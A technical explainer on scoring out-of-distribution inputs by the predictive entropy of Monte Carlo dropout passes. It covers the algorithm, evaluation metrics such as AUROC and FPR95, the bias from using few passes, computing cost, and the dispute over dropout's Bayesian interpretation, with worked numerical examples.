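# Predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout as an out-of-distribution score

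## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector for it judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input differs from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters because a classifier returns an answer for any input of the right size and format, even one that belongs to none of its classes. One proposed sign that an input is out of distribution is high predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. To compute this entropy, an engineer runs the input through a neural network many times, switching off a different random set of internal units each time, then averages the class probabilities and measures how evenly the average is spread over the classes.

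A classifier for handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit, and its last step turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If the input is a handwritten letter A, the probabilities still sum to one over the digits 0 to 9, and any answer is wrong because there is no eleventh output for "none of these". *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) includes the general case in its statement of the problem, where a model that can only output its training classes misclassifies every input from any other class. A detector can flag such an input for a person or another system to handle, but it cannot correct the answer.

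### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another source, for example one whose true class was absent from training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a standard benchmark for OOD detectors, gives a formal definition. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies on pairs of input and label to which the training distribution gives almost none. An input can therefore be OOD because of its label alone. For example, a capital O drawn as a plain ring can match a zero pixel for pixel. If the training data contain only digits, the ring labeled "letter O" never occurs in them, so it is OOD, but no score computed from the image alone could distinguish it from the zero.

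"Another source" covers several different situations. The input may belong to a new class, which is called semantic shift, or to a familiar class under changed conditions, such as blur or a different camera, which is called covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), reports that most work on detection targets only new classes. Under this rule, a blurry image of a dog counts as ID because a classifier that knows dogs should cope with blur. *COOkeD* (2025) adopts the same rule. The survey allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where the designers may want the model to reject anything that departs from its training conditions. Flagging the same blurred image can therefore count as a false alarm in one study and a correct detection in another, so a reader comparing detectors has to check which rule each study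 used.

Some test inputs belong to no class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tests whether a detector can separate photographs from noise images, in which every pixel value is drawn independently at random.

Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training classes. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier trained on these classes, Zhang and colleagues count a photograph of an apple as near-OOD, because it is also an ordinary picture of a single object, and a handwritten digit as far-OOD. They had to remove 1,203 images from one near-OOD test set because those images overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

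For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to group the OOD sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. A "near" set for ImageNet is one on which those detectors perform poorly, and calling it "near" doesn't explain why they do.

Near-OOD inputs can look very similar to the training data. Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on photographs of the Viceroy butterfly, which is not one of the training classes but looks almost exactly like the Monarch, which is. Every classifier labelled more than half of the Viceroys as Monarchs. Some detectors also have trouble with inputs that are wildly different from the training data, so *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" group beyond far-OOD.

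### Logits, softmax and entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit to 5 increases its class's probability to about 0.98. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, modest differences between them can produce near-certainty. Softmax also discards the logits' overall level, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) consider this loss of information a real handicap for detectors that rely on softmax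 outputs.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

A class with probability zero adds nothing to H. If one class holds all the probability, H is 0. If all K classes share it equally, H reaches its maximum, ln K, which is about 2.30 for ten digits. An even split between two digits gives ln 2, or 0.69. An output with 0.91 on one digit and 0.01 on each of the other nine gives 0.50, which is much closer to the confident end of the range. The entropy of one ordinary run of the network, which Raina and Schmah call softmax entropy, is already a usable OOD score, with a high value counting as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

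A flat output can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, or from inconsistent labels. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that this uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true probability of every class for that image. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about those true probabilities, and it should shrink as the training data grow.

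The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than these definitions suggest. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that it depends on the set-up, since measuring an extra feature of each input may separate two classes that overlapped. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. It argues that some epistemic uncertainty survives any quantity of data from the same source and disappears only with data from somewhere else. Letters shown to a digit classifier seem to fit this description, because another million digits would teach the network very little about the letter A.

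### Dropout as a training method

Dropout was originally a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) set each hidden unit to zero with probability 0.5 every time the network processed a training example. A unit therefore could not depend on particular other units being present, and had to compute something useful alongside many different combinations of them. The best published result for a plain feedforward network on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, had been 160 errors. Dropout on the hidden units reduced that to about 130, and also dropping a random fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

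A network with N hidden units contains 2ᴺ possible thinned networks, one for every choice of which units to keep, and they all share the same weights. Hinton and colleagues wanted the average prediction of these networks without having to run them all. So at test time they switched dropout off, kept every unit, and halved the outgoing weights because twice as many units were active. In practice, this single run performed about as well as averaging over many thinned networks. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps dropout on at test time and averages the predictions of many thinned networks.

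### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and flags every input that scores at or above it. Raina and Schmah describe the usual practice of setting the threshold on held-out ID inputs, for instance at the level that flags 5% of them. This needs no OOD examples, which helps because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs the model will receive.

Suppose a digit classifier produces these entropy scores for five digits and five letters (the numbers are invented):

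| Group | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Digits (ID) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 |
| Letters (OOD) | 0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 |

A threshold of 1.0 catches three letters and wrongly flags one digit. Lowering it to 0.6 catches a fourth letter without flagging another digit, but catching the last letter requires a threshold of 0.4, which also flags a second digit. Every threshold gives a different trade-off, so researchers prefer to report a figure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

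The most common measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. With five of each, there are 25 pairs. The letter at 0.4 scores higher than three digits, the letters at 0.8 and 1.1 each score higher than four, and the letters at 1.5 and 1.9 each score higher than all five. The letter therefore scores higher in 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 21/25, or 0.84. (A tie would count as half a pair.) An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect one has 1, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank ID inputs above OOD inputs.

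FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is a single point on the curve. It is the share of ID inputs the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, so lower is better. Catching four of the five letters would be only 80%, so here the detector has to catch all five. The threshold drops to 0.4, two of the five digits are flagged, and FPR95 is 40%.

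Papers differ on which group they call "positive". Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, as the calculation above does, and so do Raina and Schmah. Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as positive. Under their convention, the threshold must accept 95% of the digits, and FPR95 is the share of letters it also accepts. In the example, accepting all five digits puts the cut-off just above 1.2, which also accepts three letters, so FPR95 becomes 60% even though the detector is the same. AUROC is the same under both conventions because the same 25 pairs are ranked the same way, but FPR95 figures from different papers may not measure the same thing.

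Neither figure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 inputs are letters and the rest are digits, and the detector's threshold catches every letter but also flags 40% of the digits. The detector then raises 396 false alarms and 10 correct ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and also reported a measure based on precision, the share of flags that are correct.

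### The maximum softmax probability baseline

That 2016 paper is the usual starting point for the field. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". The proposed score is the probability of the top class from a single run of the network, and a low value is treated as suspicious. Galil and colleagues trace the use of this probability as a measure of confidence back to 1995. Hendrycks and Gimpel turned it into a baseline by testing it across images, text and speech with fixed measures that others could reuse.

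In their digit experiment, described at the start of this section, they trained a small network on MNIST and gave it typeface letters from a collection called notMNIST. The average top-class probability was 92% on the letters and 91% on random Gaussian noise, both higher than the 86% average on the digits that the network got wrong. These numbers are badly misleading as measures of confidence. But a detector only needs the digits as a whole to score higher than the letters, and they mostly did, with an AUROC of 0.85.

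The baseline is still in use, now alongside many other detectors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared it with 20 of them on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture but were trained differently. No detector was best in every case, and more accurate classifiers did not reliably give better detection. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the level reached by the standard training recipe, then fell slightly.

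In a footnote to their 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported scoring each input by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its softmax output from the uniform distribution. For K classes that divergence equals ln K minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs in the reverse order of entropy. They found that its results closely tracked those of the maximum softmax probability. Entropy and maximum probability can still disagree on a single input, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the first set has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 1.04.

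## How is the entropy score computed from dropout passes?

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean class probabilities over many passes, where each pass is one run of the network with dropout on. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) named this averaging MC dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They acknowledged that other researchers had already averaged dropout passes to combine models, and they contributed a Bayesian interpretation of the average. The method does not change the trained network, so an engineer can use it on any classifier that already has dropout layers.

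### The algorithm

For a classifier with K classes, the procedure for one input is:

1. Put the network in test mode, then switch only the dropout layers back to training mode.
2. Run the input through the network T times, drawing a new random dropout mask each time.
3. Apply softmax to the logits of each pass, which gives T sets of class probabilities.
4. Average the T probabilities of each class.
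5. Compute the Shannon entropy of the averaged probabilities.
6. If a score between 0 and 1 is more convenient, divide by ln K.
7. Flag the input if the score reaches a threshold.

If pₜₖ is the probability of class k on pass t, steps 4 and 5 are

p̄ₖ = (p₁ₖ + … + p_Tₖ) / T

H = −(p̄₁ ln p̄₁ + … + p̄_K ln p̄_K)

Smith and Gal (2018) give the same two formulas in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* and call the result "predictive entropy".

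The first step, turning dropout on at test time, is easy to get wrong because deep-learning software usually has one setting that puts the whole network in training or test mode. Training mode also changes batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each unit's values by a mean and a variance. In test mode, the layer uses fixed averages from training. In training mode, it computes the mean and variance from the current batch, so an image's score would depend on the other images in the batch. *CIFAR-10 vs GTSRB DNN uncertainty estimation using Monte Carlo Dropout*, a tutorial in the documentation of the deep-learning toolkit Eclipse Aidge, avoids this with a function that switches only the layers whose names begin with "Dropout". If dropout is left off, all T passes are identical and the score is just softmax entropy. Running one input twice and comparing the outputs will reveal this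 mistake.

The tutorial's code also replaces any averaged probability below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹² before taking the logarithm, because a computer cannot evaluate 0 × ln 0.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with three classes processes one image in four passes:

| Pass | Class A | Class B | Class C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
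| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

The predictive entropy is 0.93 nats (natural-log units). The maximum for three classes is ln 3, or 1.10, so the normalised score is 0.84. Class A is still the top prediction at 55%, but the score is high because the third pass gave class B the highest probability and the probability of A varied widely across the other passes.

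Dividing by ln K makes the scale easier to read but doesn't change AUROC or FPR95, since it divides every input's score by the same number. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) give the range of predictive entropy as 0 to 1, which is right for their two-class problems if the logarithms are in base 2. With natural logarithms, the maximum would be 0.69. Normalised scores still aren't directly comparable between classifiers with different numbers of classes. An even split between two classes scores 1 when there are only two classes, 0.30 with ten and 0.10 with a thousand.

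### Setting the threshold

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* that a low entropy threshold requires very confident predictions. For example, with two classes and a threshold of 0.1 bits (the base-2 unit), the averaged probability of the top class must be at least about 0.987 for an input to pass. If the network rarely reaches that probability, the detector would flag most of its familiar inputs.

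Setting the threshold on held-out ID data avoids this. For example, to flag 5% of 1,000 held-out images, an engineer runs them through the full procedure and uses the 50th highest score as the threshold. Training images would give too low a threshold, because the network has been fitted to them and tends to be more confident on them. The number of passes and the dropout rate also need to match those in later use, since both affect the scores.

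### Scores that resemble predictive entropy

Several other quantities computed from the same network have similar names. The closest is expected entropy, which reverses steps 4 and 5 by taking the entropy of each pass and then averaging the entropies. In the example, expected entropy is (0.39 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 1.00) / 4, or 0.77, while predictive entropy is 0.93. Expected entropy is never larger than predictive entropy. The difference is greatest when every pass is confident but the passes contradict one another. For example, if two passes give (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has an entropy of zero, so expected entropy is zero, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69.

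The difference between predictive and expected entropy, 0.15 in the four-pass example, is the mutual information, which many studies use as the score instead. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) computes mutual information from 20 passes. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, ranks OOD inputs by a measure of epistemic uncertainty and uses total uncertainty to decide when a classifier should withhold its answer. Smith and Gal list earlier studies that used expected entropy, mutual information or the variance of the passes to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. A result labelled "MC dropout" may therefore be based on any of these scores.

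With a single dropout pass, predictive entropy and expected entropy are equal, and both include the noise of one random mask. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) compares a run with dropout off, a single pass with dropout on, and an average of several passes to separate the effect of the random masks from the effect of averaging.

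Averaging the logits of the passes and applying softmax once at the end gives a different quantity. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022), a study of pairs of separately trained networks, notes that adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Averaging the logits therefore gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. For the four passes above, the result is about (0.59, 0.30, 0.11), with an entropy of 0.92, almost the same as 0.93.

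Averaging the probabilities and averaging the logits can give very different results when one pass is extreme. Suppose one pass gives (0.9999, 0.0001) and another gives (0.2, 0.8). Averaging the probabilities gives about (0.60, 0.40), with an entropy of 0.67. Averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives about (0.98, 0.02), with an entropy of 0.10, because the first pass's large logit gap outweighs the second's smaller gap in the other direction, so a detector that averaged logits would treat this input as familiar.

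Dropout training doesn't determine which average is right. According to *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018), the arithmetic and geometric means correspond to two different probability models, and ordinary dropout training optimises a lower bound on the objectives of both. The choice seems to matter little for classification accuracy. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) used networks small enough to run all 2²⁰ dropout masks, about a million, and combined the predictions both ways on seven tasks. The test errors never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points. However, test error depends only on which class came top, and two averages can agree on the top class and still have very different entropies, as in the example with the extreme pass.

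The third quantity is the softmax entropy from one run with dropout off. This run is related to the average of the logits. *Maxout Networks* (2013) reviews the result that, for a single softmax layer, halving the weights and running once gives exactly the renormalised geometric mean of the predictions over all masks. In deeper networks the match is only approximate, and *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) described the quality of the approximation as "largely unknown".

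If a network's only dropout layer sits just before the last layer, the logits depend linearly on the mask, so averaging them over many passes reproduces the logits of the run with dropout off. Anything dropout adds to the entropy score in such a network comes from applying softmax to each pass before averaging.

### The effect of using too few passes

The T masks are a random sample of all possible masks, so a second set of T passes on the same image would give a slightly different score. The score is also too low on average. Let p be the class probabilities averaged over all possible masks, and let q be the average over T independent passes. Values of q scatter around p without bias, but entropy is concave (its graph bends downwards), so a deviation in one direction lowers the entropy more than an equal deviation in the opposite direction raises it.

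Expanding the entropy around p to second order gives the size of the error:

H(q) ≈ H(p) − Σ (1 + ln pₖ)(qₖ − pₖ) − ½ Σ (qₖ − pₖ)² / pₖ

Averaged over many sets of T passes, the middle term disappears because qₖ equals pₖ on average. The squared error in the last term averages to vₖ/T, where vₖ is the variance of class k's probability from one pass to the next. This leaves

average of H(q) ≈ H(p) − (1/2T) Σ vₖ/pₖ

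If every pass gives the same probabilities, the variances are zero and so is the error. The more the passes disagree, the further the score falls short. In the four-pass example, the estimated variances are 0.083, 0.072 and 0.002. Dividing each by its class's average probability and adding the results gives 0.37. The shortfall is then about 0.37/8, or 0.05 nats, so the score with unlimited passes would be nearer 0.97 than 0.93. With 30 passes and the same amount of disagreement, the shortfall would be 0.006.

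*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for independent passes, the average shortfall exactly equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative. The paper derives this result for mutual information, but the whole shortfall comes from the predictive entropy because the estimate of expected entropy is unbiased.

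The shortfall is largest when each pass puts all its probability on a single class. The variance of class k is then pₖ(1 − pₖ), so the sum in the formula becomes K − 1 and the shortfall becomes (K − 1)/2T. This is the classical result for estimating entropy from a limited number of samples, which *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reviews. With ten classes and 20 passes, the shortfall is about 0.23 nats, a tenth of the maximum score.

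The approximation becomes inaccurate with many classes and few passes, but Christensen and colleagues prove a limit that always holds. Disagreement between passes can add no more to the score than the logarithm of the number of passes or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. For 1,000 classes and 20 passes, that limit is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, out of a maximum score of 6.9.

This error makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. MC dropout is supposed to help because the passes disagree more on those inputs, but their scores also fall the most when T is small. Christensen and colleagues correct this with the jackknife, which requires no extra passes. It recomputes the entropy T times, leaving out a different pass each time, then subtracts T − 1 times the average of those results from T times the original entropy. In the example, the four leave-one-out entropies average 0.9106, so the corrected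 entropy is 4 × 0.9265 − 3 × 0.9106, or about 0.97, which agrees with the formula. The correction is approximate, and they caution that it may leave some bias when T is small, especially if the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Random variation between sets of passes is often a bigger problem than the bias. Because of it, an input near the threshold may be flagged on one run and accepted on the next. For passes that vary as much as those in the example, the score's standard error is about 0.08 nats with four passes and 0.03 nats with 30, which is five times the bias with 30 passes. The bias shrinks as 1/T but the standard error only as 1/√T, so halving the standard error takes four times as many passes.

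### How many passes, and at what cost

Most recent papers that state a number use 20 or 30 passes. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) increased T from 10 to 100 in steps of ten for a network that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans and predicts their genetic type and grade. Average predictive entropy levelled off at about 20 to 30 passes, so they chose 30. This is good evidence that the bias has become small, but weaker evidence that each patient's score is stable, because random errors largely cancel when the scores of many patients are averaged.

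The Eclipse Aidge tutorial also uses 30 passes. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) combines dropout with an ensemble by running 20 passes on each of three separately trained networks and taking the entropy of the average over all 60 passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 200 passes for two-class problems, measures uncertainty by the standard deviation across passes, and reports no significant change with 50 or 500.

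None of these tests measured how OOD detection by predictive entropy improves as T grows. Christensen and colleagues ran an OOD test in which they varied the number of separately trained networks, rather than dropout passes, and used expected entropy and mutual information as the scores. Detection improved with both scores as the number of networks increased.

The computing cost grows in proportion to T, as *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) notes. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) gives timings for a network that labels the regions of an image:

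| Passes | Time (seconds) | AUROC of the uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.836 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.832 |
| 30 | 1.42 | 0.838 |

Going from 10 passes to 30 tripled the time and barely changed the AUROC, although the task was segmentation, not OOD detection. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes are independent and can run in parallel. With enough parallel hardware, T passes can take no longer than one ordinary pass, but they still require T times as much computation.

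Placing dropout only in the late layers also saves computation. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass, so the software can compute that part once and repeat only the rest. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses an 18-layer image network with a single dropout layer just before the last layer, which turns 512 features into ten logits. Twenty passes through that last layer take about 100,000 multiplications, very few compared with one run of the whole network. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) cites earlier work to support restricting dropout to layers near the output, and reports little benefit from more than ten passes, though its task is generating molecules.

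For networks with dropout throughout, *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops estimators designed to approximate the same averages and variances as ordinary MC dropout with less computation.

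## Why should an unfamiliar input flatten the averaged prediction?

A single network can give one class a probability close to 1 for an input far from all of its training data. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a sketch of a two-class problem with one input variable. The training data cover a limited range, and the network has learned a curve that maps the input to a logit for class 1. (One logit is enough for two classes because only the difference between the logits matters.) At a distant point x*, the logit is so large that the probability of class 1 is practically 1. But many other curves would fit the training data about as well, and their values at x* vary widely.

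Suppose five such curves give logits of 20, 12, 8, −4 and −10 at x* (the numbers are invented). The average logit is 5.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.995 and an entropy of 0.03. Averaging the five probabilities gives 0.60 and an entropy of 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. MC dropout uses passes in place of the curves, and the case for its entropy as an OOD score has three premises:

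1. Dropout masks behave like samples of plausible models, meaning models that fit the training data well.
2. Plausible models agree near the training data and disagree away from it.
3. Their disagreement survives averaging as a flatter distribution over the classes.

### Dropout masks as samples of plausible models

Bayesian statistics gives "plausible" an exact meaning. A prior p(ω) assigns a probability to every setting ω of the network's weights before any data arrive. Training inputs X with labels Y turn the prior into a posterior, p(ω | X, Y), which favours weights that make the observed labels probable. The prediction for a new input x* is an average over the posterior:

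p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for an ordinary deep network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q until its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior is as small as possible. Gal and Ghahramani choose a q for which drawing a sample is the same thing as applying dropout. The weights of layer i are

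Wᵢ = Mᵢ diag(zᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is an ordinary weight matrix, and diag(zᵢ) is a matrix with the random numbers zᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each number is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so pᵢ is the probability of keeping a unit. For example, if M has rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3) and z is (1, 0), then W has rows (2, 0) and (0.5, 0). The second column is zero, so the second unit of the previous layer contributes nothing. Training adjusts M and the biases but not the probabilities pᵢ.

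Minimising the divergence from the posterior is equivalent to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The integral measures how badly the sampled networks fit the labels. It splits into a sum over training examples, and drawing one random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of each part. For a classifier, that estimate is just the usual loss on the example with dropout on. The KL term keeps q close to the prior. With a Gaussian prior it becomes, approximately, a penalty on squared weights, which engineers already use under the name weight decay. The whole expression therefore matches the loss of a network trained with dropout and weight decay, so ordinary training has already fitted q. Running T passes then estimates the predictive integral, with q in place of the posterior:

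p(y* | x*) ≈ (1/T) Σ p(y* | x*, ω̂ₜ)

where ω̂ₜ is the set of weights that mask t leaves in place.

The step to weight decay needs some care. Dropout can produce only a finite number of weight settings, while a Gaussian prior spreads its probability continuously and gives any single setting a probability of zero. The KL divergence of one from the other is infinite. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, describes the workaround, which is to replace each point with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation σ. For one weight with trained value m, keep probability p and a prior variance of 1/l², the divergence is then roughly

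½ p l² m² − ln σ − h(p) + constant

with h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The first part is the weight decay. As σ shrinks to zero, −ln σ grows without limit, but it doesn't depend on m and so has no effect on which weights training finds. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, nevertheless count this as a defect of the theory. They call the variational objective ill-defined because the approximating distribution is singular relative to the true posterior. Ghahramani was also an author of the original derivation.

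### The dispute over the Bayesian reading

An exact posterior normally narrows as evidence accumulates. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove that the dropout distribution doesn't narrow when the dropout rate is fixed. Training minimises an average over the examples, and duplicating every example leaves that average unchanged. A thousand copies of a dataset therefore lead to the same optimal weights, and the same spread between passes, as one copy. They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, but their underlying complaint is that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

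The linear regression formulas in *Deep Insights* illustrate the difference. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w for every example. The prior on w is standard normal, the labels average 2 with a noise variance of 1, and the keep probability is 0.5.

| Training examples | Variance of the exact posterior | Variance under dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

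With more data, the exact posterior for the weight concentrates around one value. Dropout still switches the weight between zero and its trained value, and the weight's variance under dropout rises slightly because the prior shrinks the trained value less.

One way to address this problem is to learn the dropout rate. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) describes Concrete Dropout, which replaces the on/off variables with a continuous approximation so that the rate can be optimised. Learning the rate works in principle in the linear case, where *Deep Insights* proves that the optimal rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit, and the dropout distribution collapses to a single point.

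Results for deep networks in the same chapter are mixed. Gal trained networks with four hidden layers at a range of dropout rates and compared the variational bound, which measures how good q is supposed to be, with the log-likelihood on test data. For two of the three noise levels he assumed, a higher bound went with a better test result. For the third, dropping half the units gave a higher bound but a worse test result than using no dropout. One possible explanation he offers is that the rate may belong to the model and not to the approximation, in which case changing it also changes the quantity being bounded. Another is that the derivation determines only how the objective depends on the weights, and leaves the terms involving the rate arbitrary. Osband and colleagues accept that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation asymptotically, but point out that there is no guarantee of how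 fast the approximation improves or how far it remains from exact inference.

In many applications, the engineer sets the dropout rate by hand. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) lists the rate as a fixed value chosen by the user, separate from the variational parameters. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a grid search in which accuracy clearly peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and uses 12.5%. Tuning the rate this way is sensible for getting an accurate classifier, but it gives no particular reason to expect the right amount of disagreement among the dropout passes on unfamiliar inputs.

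Asgharnezhad and colleagues instead searched for a dropout rate, along with other settings, using a loss that includes predictive entropy. On a noisy toy problem, the share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 73.5% with standard MC dropout to between 76.5% and 85.5%, depending on the search algorithm. However, these figures concern mistakes on familiar data, and some of the gain may come from the new loss.

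There is also some evidence that the dropout rate matters less than the objection implies. When Gal and Ghahramani trained regression networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the lower rate gave less uncertainty early in training, but the two uncertainty estimates were almost the same by the end. Training may have adjusted the weights to compensate. However, they used only one small dataset, and *Deep Insights* says that smaller rates do reduce uncertainty when network size is fixed.

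Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of the dropout distribution as well as its width. They fitted a model with ten weights to data generated by a model of the same form. Dropout can mask ten weights in 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways, and none of the masked models matched the true one, so dropout gave the true model zero probability. Gaussian approximations to the posterior gave it a positive density. Gal and Ghahramani had expected a prediction with many separate peaks, but Le Folgoc and colleagues regard those peaks as an artefact. One peak is at the trained weights and the others are where some of those weights are set to zero, even when the true posterior has only one peak.

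The zero probability does little harm to an OOD detector, because any finite collection of networks will almost certainly miss the exact truth, even if they are trained separately. The artefact is more worrying because it means the differences between passes follow a fixed random pattern, and the data influence those differences only through the trained weights.

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that MC dropout uses a different model, in which every weight has its own on/off variable and the prior favours sparse networks. In their account, the method finds a single best value for each weight and draws the on/off variables from the prior without updating them. *Deep Insights* had earlier considered a "spike and slab" prior, which puts a lump of probability at zero and spreads the rest widely, and found that the best approximating distribution has a form close to dropout. So there is a Bayesian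 model that suits dropout better than one with the usual Gaussian prior, but the match in form doesn't determine how large the dropout rate should be.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed deep ensembles, prefer not to interpret dropout as Bayesian when the dropout rate hasn't been tuned to the data. They see the network as an ensemble whose members share weights, much as Hinton and colleagues first described dropout. On this view, averaging the passes is still a reasonable way to combine models, but the amount of disagreement among the passes no longer has a theoretical meaning, and only tests can establish whether it rises on unfamiliar inputs.

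### Disagreement away from the training data

Dropout training encourages the passes to agree on the training inputs. In the linear regression of *Deep Insights*, the squared error averaged over all masks equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction across masks. Minimising this loss therefore reduces the variance, but only at the training inputs. The loss does not push the passes apart on other inputs, so any disagreement on an unfamiliar input comes from how this kind of model extrapolates.

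Even exact Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, describe a model class with just two hypotheses, g and h, which give different answers for every input. If the data come from g, they will soon rule out h. No epistemic uncertainty then remains for any input, even one that looks nothing like the data, so it can't be used to detect OOD inputs.

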